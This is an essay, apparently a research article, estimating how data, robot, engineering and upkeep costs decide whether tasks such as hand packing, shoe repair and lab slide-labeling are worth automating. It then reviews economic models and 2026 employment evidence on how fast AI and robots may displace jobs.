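The robot has to last just over four years to break even, and its working life is uncertain too. *World Robotics 2025*, the International Federation of Robotics' statistical yearbook (Müller, 2025), assumes that industrial robots last 12 years on average and says the true figure may be closer to 15. But it expects low-cost robots to last less than five years. Agility wrote $2.8 million off its equipment in 2025, which Sankar interprets as the company retiring older robots early.

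Some of the better inputs may already be available. Ultra Robotics, a Brooklyn company, rents out OP1, a stationary two-armed robot that had packed more than 500,000 orders by October, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Ultra's $62M Bet* (2026). Humanoid.Guide's *Operator (OP1)* lists it at $80,000 but marks the entry "Not Verified". Agility might reach that price too. It hopes to cut the cost of building a Digit from $150,000 to $30,000 once it makes 10,000 a year, and passing on the whole saving would lower the price to $80,000.

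Ultra says one OP1 can process up to 1,000 items a day (Deutscher, 2026, *Warehouse robot maker Ultra Robotics bags $62M*). Over 24 hours that is 42 items an hour, or about 70% of a person's speed if an item takes a person a minute. With Agility's fees for upkeep and set-up, an $80,000 robot at that speed would gain only $13,000 on two shifts, but about $160,000 if it ran around the clock on working days. So packing is already close to worth automating in a busy warehouse, and a lack of data isn't the obstacle in a quiet one.

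### Shoe and leather repair

With 200 operations, collecting 100 hours of data for each costs about $2.7 million, one hour each about $27,000, and five minutes each about $2,200. For a shop that employs one repairer at the mean wage of $39,160 a year, the first amount equals 68 years of wages, the second eight months, and the third three weeks. Employees across the whole trade earn about $292 million a year, so even the largest amount is less than 1% of their annual wages.

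The trade's total is rough. It leaves out the self-employed, who probably include many cobblers, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* counts people who make shoes, luggage and saddles as well as those who repair them.

In the next table, the robot does all 2,000 hours of the employee's yearly work at the same speed, and the owner spends a tenth of those hours supervising it. Each pair takes half an hour. The robot ruins one pair in 100, and the shop pays the customer $100 for each ruined pair. These are all assumptions, and most favor the robot.

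| Cost per shop over five years | One shop, 100 hours of data per operation | One shop, one hour | One shop, five minutes | 100 shops, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | $2,660,000 | $26,600 | $2,200 | $26,600 |
| Engineering (assumed) | $160,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 | $1,600 |
| Robot (Agility) | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Software and maintenance (Agility) | $180,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
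| Site set-up (Agility) | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Supervision (assumed) | $27,300 | $27,300 | $27,300 | $27,300 |
| Ruined shoes (assumed) | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $3,267,300 | $633,900 | $609,500 | $475,500 |
| Pay replaced | $272,800 | $272,800 | $272,800 | $272,800 |

Data makes up 81% of the cost in the first column, the usual version of the cobbler's case. When each operation needs only an hour of data, data drops to 4% of the cost and the robot becomes the largest item, followed by its upkeep and the engineer. Sharing among 100 shops cuts each shop's data cost as much as a hundredfold improvement in sample efficiency would, and also spreads the cost of the engineer.

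The shop would lose money on the robot even if data and engineering were free, because the robot would have only one person's work to do. The $36,000 annual fee for software and maintenance is nearly as much as the repairer's wage. If 100 shops shared the data, the shop would lose about $2,600 over five years even if the robot were free.

No single change to the table reverses this conclusion, but two together can. Sankar reports that servicing a Digit costs Agility about $15,000 a year. If shops paid only that and the robot cost $80,000, each of the 100 shops would gain about $22,000.

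The amount of data needed can decide whether automating leather work is profitable. Suppose a factory has enough bench work for ten robots on two shifts, which is the work of 20 people, and the other assumptions stay the same. The factory gains about $32,000 per robot if each operation needs one hour of data, and loses about $231,000 if each needs 100 hours. The break-even point is around 13 hours per operation, so a factory owner would have good reason to watch how quickly data needs are falling.

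The calculation for a central repair workshop would be the same, except that customers' shoes would have to be sent there and back. The $32,000 gain is about 80 cents a pair, which wouldn't cover the postage.

A robot maker also has bigger markets available. If each robot did the work of two people, replacing every employee in the shoe and leather trade would take about 3,700 robots, compared with 280,000 for hand packing. Agility plans to have about 25,000 Digits working in 2035. It could sell all of them for packing and still fill less than a tenth of that market, so it has little reason to build a robot that resoles shoes.

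### One laboratory's slides

In the desk task, which comes from Patel's dinner, a biologist decides whether each dot on a slide is a macrophage or only looks like one. The task needs no robot, and the numbers are much smaller. Nearly all of them are assumptions because the job is so specific.

Suppose the biologist's time costs $60 an hour and she spends two hours a week judging dots, at five seconds each. Over five years of 50 working weeks, the judging takes 500 hours and costs $30,000. The lab changes its stain or its microscope settings twice a year and labels a new set of dots each time, so it needs eleven sets, counting the first. An engineer takes two weeks to build the system and half a day to retrain and test it after each change. The biologist rechecks one dot in 20.

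The table compares three amounts of data. The last column uses in-context learning with 20 examples, at an assumed price of one cent per dot judged.

| Cost over five years | 20,000 labeled dots per set | 2,000 labeled dots per set | 20 examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling | $18,300 | $1,800 | $20 |
| Engineering | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Retraining and testing | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
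| Biologist's checks | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Model fees | none | none | $3,600 |
| Total | $31,800 | $15,300 | $17,100 |
| Pay replaced | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

At 20,000 dots per set, labeling is the largest cost and takes up about 306 of the 500 hours the system saves. At 2,000, labeling costs almost nothing and engineering becomes the largest cost. Going down to 20 examples raises the total cost slightly, because the model's fees are higher than the cost of labeling 2,000.

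Whether the system saves money depends far more on the hours the task takes than on the pay of the person doing it. If a technician did the judging at the mean wage for inspectors and testers, $25.70 an hour plus benefits, the 2,000-dot system would still save about $4,600. With 2,000 dots per set, the system saves money only if the biologist spends at least about an hour a week on the task. If a coding agent cut the engineering cost to $500, that minimum would fall to 27 minutes a week, or about 22 hours a year.

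Patel's objection on the Dwarkesh Podcast was mainly about the rest of the job, where people do a hundred things a day that need judgment and vary from day to day. If a biologist's 2,000-hour year were split equally among 100 tasks, each would take 20 hours a year and none would be worth automating, even with the coding agent.

The margin is narrow, however. If agents also cut the cost of retraining and testing from $4,000 to $1,000, tasks that take 12 hours a year would be worth automating, and so would all 100 of the biologist's tasks. For this kind of desk work, the cost of upkeep probably matters more than the cost of training examples.

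### Common errors in these estimates

The tables make it possible to put a price on four mistakes.

1. Counting a job as one task. Someone who treats shoe repair as a single task needing 100 hours of data will budget $13,300 and end up about $2.6 million short. The same mistake makes desk jobs look easier to automate than they are.

2. Ignoring failures. A packing robot with a 96% success rate, the figure from the Mercedes-Benz trial, loses money where one with 99% makes it. Improvements are worth a lot for the same reason. Nomagic, which makes warehouse robots, says a new model halved the errors that needed human help at its logistics customers, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nomagic AI lab led by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*. Halving failures from 1% would add $12,000 to the vendor's gain per robot, and if one attendant could then watch 20 robots instead of ten, it would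 add another $26,000.

3. Pricing data for one firm when a vendor would pool it. This mistake turns a gain of $46,000 per packing robot into a loss of $80,000. Vendors do pool data. OP1 robots share what their sensors record, and Ultra uses it to improve the models that all of its robots run on. The opposite mistake is to assume pooling where it can't happen. Another lab's labeled dots may be useless to the biologist, although both labs could use the same software.

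4. Leaving out the cost of setting up each site. At Agility's fee, deploying 1,000 packing robots costs $20 million, nearly 17 times the $1.2 million for their data, and a second thousand robots would cost another $20 million to deploy but need no new data. Formic, a Chicago company, rents robots that pack cases and stack pallets in more than 100 American facilities. In Dina (2026), in *Formic raises $50M to move factory robots beyond single tasks*, one of its investors says that as robots get smarter, the bottleneck moves to "deploying, servicing and financing" them in real plants. The investor has an interest in saying so, but the packing table agrees. Set-up can also recur. If a warehouse needed an engineer for more than about two weeks a year to adjust each robot to new cartons or a new layout, the vendor's whole gain would be gone. Ultra says OP1 takes only a few hours to set up, which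 would remove much of this cost if it holds in most warehouses.

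## From single tasks to the pace of job loss

The vendor's 1,000 packing robots would do the work of about 2,000 packers, but automating a single task, such as sealing cartons, does not immediately eliminate any packer's job. O*NET lists 12 tasks for hand packers, and a warehouse that automates one still needs people for the other 11.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) turns this into a formula. A job's core tasks are the ones machines must all take over before the job disappears completely. If machines can do a share β of all tasks in the economy, and a job's τ core tasks are a random sample of them, the chance that machines can do the whole job is

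β^τ

The table treats every task on O*NET's lists as a core task.

| Share of all tasks machines can do | Whole packing job (12 tasks) | Whole shoe repair job (26 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | almost zero |
| 90% | 28% | 6% |
| 95% | 54% | 26% |
| 99% | 89% | 77% |

For packing, the chance rises by 28 percentage points while machines learn the first 90% of tasks, and by another 61 percentage points while they learn the next 9%. Steady progress on tasks can therefore lead to a late and sudden loss of whole jobs.

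The formula probably makes this look more sudden than it would be, because the tasks in a job are not a random sample. A robot that can fill a carton can probably learn to seal one, so the packing tasks would tend to be automated together, and earlier.

People can also lose work while their occupation survives. If machines take over a quarter of the work of 20 packers, the warehouse can pack the same number of cartons with 15. It would keep all 20 only if lower costs brought in a third more orders.

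The tasks that remain after automation may become more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor's argument that when every step of a process has to succeed, making some steps cheaper or more reliable raises the value of the others. An insurer that no longer pays adjusters to type up invoices may pay more for good judgment on disputed claims.

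In the economic model of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the benefit of automating a step also depends on whether AI can do the steps next to it. Suppose software can read a garage invoice and write the payment letter, but can't compare the invoice with the customer's policy. An adjuster has to check what the software read, make the comparison and hand the case back, so the software saves little time. Once it can do the middle step, the insurer can automate all three. Software could therefore improve for years with little effect on jobs, and then a small further improvement could have a large effect.

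### How many tasks lie near the threshold

The pace of job loss also depends on how many tasks are close to being worth automating. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and each has a maximum price that a firm would pay for a system to do it. If those prices are spread evenly from $1,000 to $100 million, with 20 tasks in each tenfold step, halving the cost of a system makes about six more tasks worth automating. If 60 of the tasks instead have prices between $1 million and $2 million, a fall in cost from $2 million to $1 million makes all 60 worth automating.

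Svanberg and colleagues found that some image recognition tasks aren't worth even a $1,000 system, while others would justify spending over $100 million. They conclude that costs have to fall exponentially for the share of work worth automating to rise linearly.

Where each firm pays for its own system, firms of different sizes would be able to afford automation at different times, which is a good reason to expect gradual change. That reason is weaker where a vendor serves a whole trade. For example, a shared system for bakeries could become affordable for most of them in the same year.

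### A model in which work produces the data

Farboodi and colleagues have built the most complete model of how data affects the pace. Because data is a by-product of work, the data about task i grows with its output:

D_i(t) = D_i(0) + all the output of task i since the start

A machine's productivity at the task then rises with the data:

ψ_i^K = f_i × D_i^η

Here D is the amount of data, and f_i measures how useful data is for task i. f_i would be low for a task with many steps and rare feedback. The exponent η lies between 0 and 1 and measures how quickly the benefit of extra data diminishes. If η is 0.2, ten times the data makes the machine 58% more productive.

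The long-run result also depends on σ, which measures how easily one task's output can replace another's. If packing becomes 1% cheaper relative to trucking, buyers use σ% more packing relative to trucking. σ is probably low for these two tasks, since a packed carton is no use until someone delivers it.

Farboodi and colleagues prove that machines eventually take over all tasks if

σ ≤ 1/η

With η at 0.2, the limit is 5, so the condition fails only if tasks replace each other very easily. When σ is low, the economy can't do without the tasks that people still perform. As the automated tasks get cheaper, capital and effort move to the ones that lag behind. As people do more of those tasks, they produce more data about them, until machines can do the tasks more cheaply than people.

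When σ is above 1/η and tasks differ enough in how well they use data, automation stops partway. Capital flows to the tasks machines already do well, which produces more data about those tasks, and people keep the rest permanently.

Data spillovers remove this exception. If data about packing helps a robot stitch bags, and data about stitching bags helps it stitch shoes, then packing data indirectly helps automate the cobbler's work. When chains like this connect all tasks, machines take over all of them in the long run, whatever the values of σ and η.

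Two assumptions make this result less threatening to cobblers than it sounds. The model assumes that producers share their data freely, whereas real firms guard theirs. It also assumes that machines can do every task from the start, if badly. Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true of many real tasks. They call this a "cold start" problem and say that paid labeling or workplace recording might solve it, but nobody has a reason to pay for either in shoe repair.

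### The slow tail

Full automation in this model can take a very long time. If the stock of machines is fixed, the share of tasks that people perform eventually shrinks as

t^(−η/(1−η))

With η at one third, this is t^−0.5. The table compares it with a path on which the share falls at a constant rate of about 12% a year and reaches the same level at year 10.

| Year | Share of tasks people do, falling as t^−0.5 | Share falling at a constant yearly rate |
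|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 32% | 32% |
| 20 | 22% | 9% |
| 50 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.0003% |

With η at 0.2, the value in the paper's simulations, people would still do 56% of tasks at year 10 and 32% at year 100. Machines could do these tasks too, but people, like the cobbler, would keep them because they do them more cheaply.

The years in the table are arbitrary, because the formula doesn't determine how long one unit of time lasts. The slowdown starts only once new data outweighs the data that existed at the beginning. In one simulation with a large initial stock of data, automation proceeds at a nearly steady pace and slows noticeably only when machines do about 95% of tasks. The remaining 5% would give most workers little protection.

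In the simulations, spillovers raise the level of automation but leave its long-run speed about the same.

### Core and periphery

Spillovers can be strong among some tasks and weak elsewhere. Farboodi and colleagues divide the economy into a data-rich core, such as software, and a periphery that learns little from the core's data. Machines take over the core first, and people keep doing the work in the periphery as long as little data reaches it from the core.

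Faster progress in the core can delay automation in the periphery, because investors earn more by adding machines to the core. According to the paper's formula, this happens only when σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, a more productive core makes machines cheaper relative to workers, and the periphery is automated sooner. The effect of a boom in coding software on warehouse jobs therefore depends on the value of σ, which nobody knows precisely.

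Firms also ignore the benefit that their data brings to others later. When σ is below 1/η, a planner maximizing output over time would direct more capital to data-poor tasks than the market does, at least at first. China's state-funded robot training centers could in principle do this, but folding clothes, one of the tasks they train robots to do, is not especially neglected.

### Wages and investment

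In the model, wages under full automation rise for a while and then level off. Cheap machine output makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but displaced workers crowd into those tasks, and in the long run the two effects cancel. Output keeps growing, so the workers' share of income shrinks toward zero. If automation stops partway, wages grow without limit.

These predictions are about pay, not layoffs, because the model has no unemployment. Every displaced worker moves straight into a task that people still do, so when people do 10% of tasks, ten times as many work on each one as when people did them all. In reality, packers would need time to retrain, and some would never find comparable work.

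The slow tail also depends on the assumption that the stock of machines is fixed. When Farboodi and colleagues let households in their model save and invest, the stock grows. More machines produce more output and therefore more data, which makes every machine more productive. Output then becomes infinite in a finite time, and machines do every task by that date, but wages still level off.

Infinite output is impossible, so the sensible reading is that growth speeds up until something outside the model, such as energy, runs short. This version also treats all tasks as identical, which leaves out the hard cases that make up the tail. Still, it makes the slow tail seem specific to economies that can't build machines quickly.

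### If AI learns as efficiently as people

Forethought expects an abrupt change for a different reason. It divides the future into three phases. In the first, AI becomes as good as people at AI research. In the second, it improves its own software very rapidly inside data centers. In the third, it learns the jobs in the rest of the economy.

Forethought expects AI to learn as sample-efficiently as people by the end of the second phase. Developers might achieve this by improving training from scratch or in-context learning, by having AI generate practice material from a few real recordings, or by finding a new approach. Forethought is unsure about training from scratch and more confident about in-context learning. GEN-1.5, which attempted short tasks after a single recording, is a small step in that direction for robots.

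Forethought guesses that, with the four months of workplace recordings it proposes, AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the second phase.

Forethought accepts that the second phase would have its own data problems. Today's models understand current AI techniques partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about them, and no such material would exist for a technique AI had just invented. Data better than the best human work would also be harder to make. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the phase.

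The one-year estimate counts from an event with no set date. Forethought itself thinks data shortages might significantly delay the first phase, because there is plenty of code to learn from but few recordings of good research judgment. So someone who accepts the whole argument could still expect hand packers to keep their jobs for a long time.

### From better learning to physical work

Forethought's plan for checking that a learning method works outside the data center is to develop it on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and on a few real-world tasks, and repeat the process. A method developed on programming that then learned an unfamiliar accounting system would have shown that it can cope with new rules.

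Rapid automation of digital tasks would be weaker evidence about leatherwork. Software can attempt a digital task thousands of times an hour and often get immediate feedback. A badly glued sole may take a month to come loose, and faster chips don't shorten that wait. The delay can be overcome, since human apprentices face it too and learn the trade within a year. But they learn by handling shoes as well as by watching, and a robot would also have to practice.

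Better learning also would not remove the cost of the robot, which was the largest expense for packing and made the one-person repair shop lose money even with free data. Better learning would help more by making robots faster or more reliable.

Automating physical work also requires building the robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) reports that the world's factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and installed over 600,000 that year. Manufacturers also shipped almost 250,000 service robots for professional use, an increase of 24%. IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) reports 38,000 industrial robot installations in the United States.

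Replacing America's hand packers would take 280,000 robots. That is more than seven years of American installations, even if no other industry received a robot.

If AI learned ten million physical jobs overnight and each robot could do the work of two people, the economy would need 5 million new robots, as many as all the world's factories have now. If installations kept growing by 11% a year, as they did in 2025, and all the new robots went to these jobs, installing them would take almost six years. If installations doubled every year, they would all be in place during the third year.

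Very capable AI might speed up the automation of physical work by designing cheaper robots and better factories. But suppliers would still have to build the factories and make the motors, so a year seems too short for most physical work. The argument for automation within a year is much stronger for desk work, because automating it requires computing power and access to a firm's systems but no new machines on the premises.

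### Falling costs and ordinary job turnover

Svanberg and colleagues modeled the pace of image-recognition automation under several assumptions. If system costs fell by 50% a year, half of vision work would be worth automating for individual firms by 2026. If they fell by 10% a year, less than half would be worth automating even in 2042.

They also modeled shared systems. If the market one system could serve grew by 20% a year, a lot of automation would follow within a decade. At 5% a year, it would take decades.

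Svanberg and colleagues compared both sets of results with ordinary job turnover. American private employers eliminated an average of 11% of jobs a year between 2017 and 2019 and created slightly more. In the scenario where costs halve every year, automation would remove 6% to 8% of vision work a year at its peak, assuming that firms automated each task as soon as doing so saved money. With shared systems, the peak would exceed 11% only briefly, if at all. They conclude that displacement would be substantial but gradual.

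That conclusion is reasonable for image recognition. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay, so losing 8% of them in a year would remove about 0.13% of all pay. It is much less reassuring for AI in general, because if machines took over 8% of all work every year, the loss would add to most of the ordinary turnover.

Comparing automation with turnover also understates the harm to workers. A packer whose warehouse closes can apply to another warehouse, but if robots pack cartons everywhere, the packer has to find a different kind of work.

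The fastest of these scenarios may be too fast even with coding agents, because the cost of upkeep has probably fallen more slowly than the cost of writing code.

### Surges or a broad rise

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), an MIT group that includes some of the same researchers, have since measured how AI's abilities spread across office work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* distinguishes two patterns. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from failing at a group of tasks to succeeding at them. In a rising tide, they improve steadily on most tasks at once.

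The researchers selected 6,648 O*NET tasks that involve enough text for a language model to help with. They wrote up to two realistic examples of each task, had five models attempt every example, and asked people with experience in the job to rate the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant that a manager could use the answer without edits. In total, they collected over 60,000 ratings of 41 models.

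The results look like a rising tide, since the models' success rate fell by only about 7 percentage points when a task took a person ten times as long. The research group METR had found a far steeper drop on programming and research tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the kind of task may explain the difference, since METR's tasks tend to have one right answer. If so, programmers may see sudden jumps in what AI can do, while most other office workers see steady gains.

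Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60% to over 70%. The table shows average results for all the models and projected results for the best models if progress continues at the same pace.

| Standard the answer meets without edits | Average of all models tested | Projection for 2030 |
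|---|---|---|
| Good enough to use | 60% | 88–97% |
| As good as an average worker's | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker's | 27% | 78–91% |

Broad, gradual improvement in AI can still feel abrupt to workers. At the start of the period, success rates ranged from 67% for the shortest tasks to 44% for the longest. At the measured pace, the longest tasks reach any given success rate two to three years after the shortest. If every employer required a 90% success rate, a very wide range of tasks would reach it within a few years of each other. But employers' standards differ, which would spread out the change.

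The study also leaves out the cost of gathering information, which is the expense that matters most to the claim about data. Each example came with everything needed to do the task, whereas an insurer has to pay somebody to collect that information from old databases and email. Mertens and colleagues say that their results measure AI's ability rather than its adoption, and that the cost of fitting AI into a firm's work could hold back small firms in particular. They also regard their projections as a fast scenario, because growth in computing power may slow.

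### Which occupations lack data

If data costs determine the order of automation, it should be possible to identify the occupations that will be automated last. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* attempts something close to this. Three AI models scored over 19,000 O*NET tasks on four factors: data abundance, how much people differ in their skill at the task, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and how far the human brain outperforms neural networks at it.

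The lowest-scoring occupations were riggers (who set up cables and hoists for heavy loads), power-line installers, quarry rock splitters, repairers of furnace linings, and roustabouts (general oil-field laborers). Online merchants, logistics analysts, graphic designers and market research analysts had the highest scores. Pharmacy technicians did too, but the three models' scores for them differed so much that the result may be an error.

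This ranking combines all four factors, so a low score doesn't prove that an occupation lacks data. But the scores for data abundance alone show a similar pattern. Occupations with more routine manual work score lower, and those that earlier research judged more exposed to language models score higher.

The index doesn't measure how much work the cost of data could be spread over. Hand packers and shoe repairers are probably both data-poor occupations, but an index of D/H would separate them. The scores are also opinions from language models, and they agree strongly with an earlier index partly because it was made with a similar method.

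Even in jobs with little training data, AI may automate the paperwork early. In the MIT study, models had their highest success rate, 69%, on the text-based tasks of installation, maintenance and repair workers, and their lowest, 49.8%, on legal tasks. AI might therefore take over a power-line installer's inspection reports long before the climbing, which would shrink the job a little but not eliminate it.

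### Employment and robots in 2026

The best-known evidence of job losses from AI comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that by September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to that of less exposed workers. By June 2026 the gap had grown to 19%, according to the paper's 2026 revision.

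Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job loss. Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people. The gap was concentrated in occupations where AI mainly does tasks in place of people, and employment was flat or rising where AI mainly assists them.

This pattern fits the claim about data fairly well. Junior staff tend to do the parts of a job that firms have written down, while experienced staff know things that no training set covers. But the evidence can't show that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

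National survey data is less alarming. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 didn't spike compared with earlier summers. It also didn't rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

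The two findings can both be true. If a graduate can't get a programming job and becomes a teacher instead, employment in an exposed occupation falls without unemployment rising. French data is consistent with this. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, while firms that use AI intensively have about as many employees as one would expect based on other firms.

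The wider American economy was healthy in August 2026. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Payroll Employment Surged in August* (2026) gives the unemployment rate as 4.1%, the lowest since June 2025. Job losses were in industries with plenty of digital records. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment rose 162,000 in August 2026* (2026) reports that employment in information fell by 23,000 that month, after average losses of 8,000 a month over the previous year. Financial jobs also declined, while construction grew, according to Gould's *Hiring rebounded in August, but long-term unemployment continued to rise* (2026).

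The claim about data predicts this order, but one month of figures is weak evidence, and interest rates or past overhiring could produce the same pattern.

The number of industrial robots is growing steadily, not surging. Manufacturers worldwide have 152 for every 10,000 employees, and South Korea has the most, at 1,066. If the number of robots kept growing by 9% a year and manufacturing employment stayed the same, the world would take about 23 years to reach South Korea's level. Most of these robots repeat one programmed motion, so the totals are weak evidence about robots that learn from demonstrations.

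### What to watch

Fast automation in the next few years wouldn't show which path the economy is on. In the table of the slow tail, the share of tasks that people do falls faster at first on the path that later slows down. To tell the paths apart, an observer has to look for changes in the pace, and for effects on the tasks and workers that automation would spare on the slow path.

| What to track | If the tail is slow | If change is abrupt |
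|---|---|---|
| AI's failure rate on office tasks, which now halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years | Takes longer and longer to halve | Halves within months |
| Data a robot needs for 99% success on an unfamiliar task | Falls for warehouse work, stays high for rare crafts | Falls to a few hours or less for both |
| Yearly robot installations | Grow by 10% to 25% | Double, after a wave of factory building |
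| The employment gap in exposed occupations | Stays mostly among young workers, through less hiring | Spreads to experienced workers, through layoffs |
| Jobs in data-poor occupations, such as rigging | Hold steady for decades | Fall within a few years of the data-rich ones |

The thresholds in the table are rough judgments. Some of the information is already public, including the robot numbers IFR publishes every autumn and the AI Economic Indicators that Brynjolfsson and colleagues maintain. Data needs are harder to track because robot makers choose which tasks to announce. Independent tests on tasks the makers didn't choose would be more useful than their announcements.

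These signs probably wouldn't appear at the same time. Firms won't order thousands of robots until they have seen one learn the job, and layoffs would come only after the robots arrived. For physical work, the earliest sign of an abrupt change would probably be a robot that can glue soles with 99% success after a few hours of demonstrations, even though its pretraining included nothing like shoe repair.
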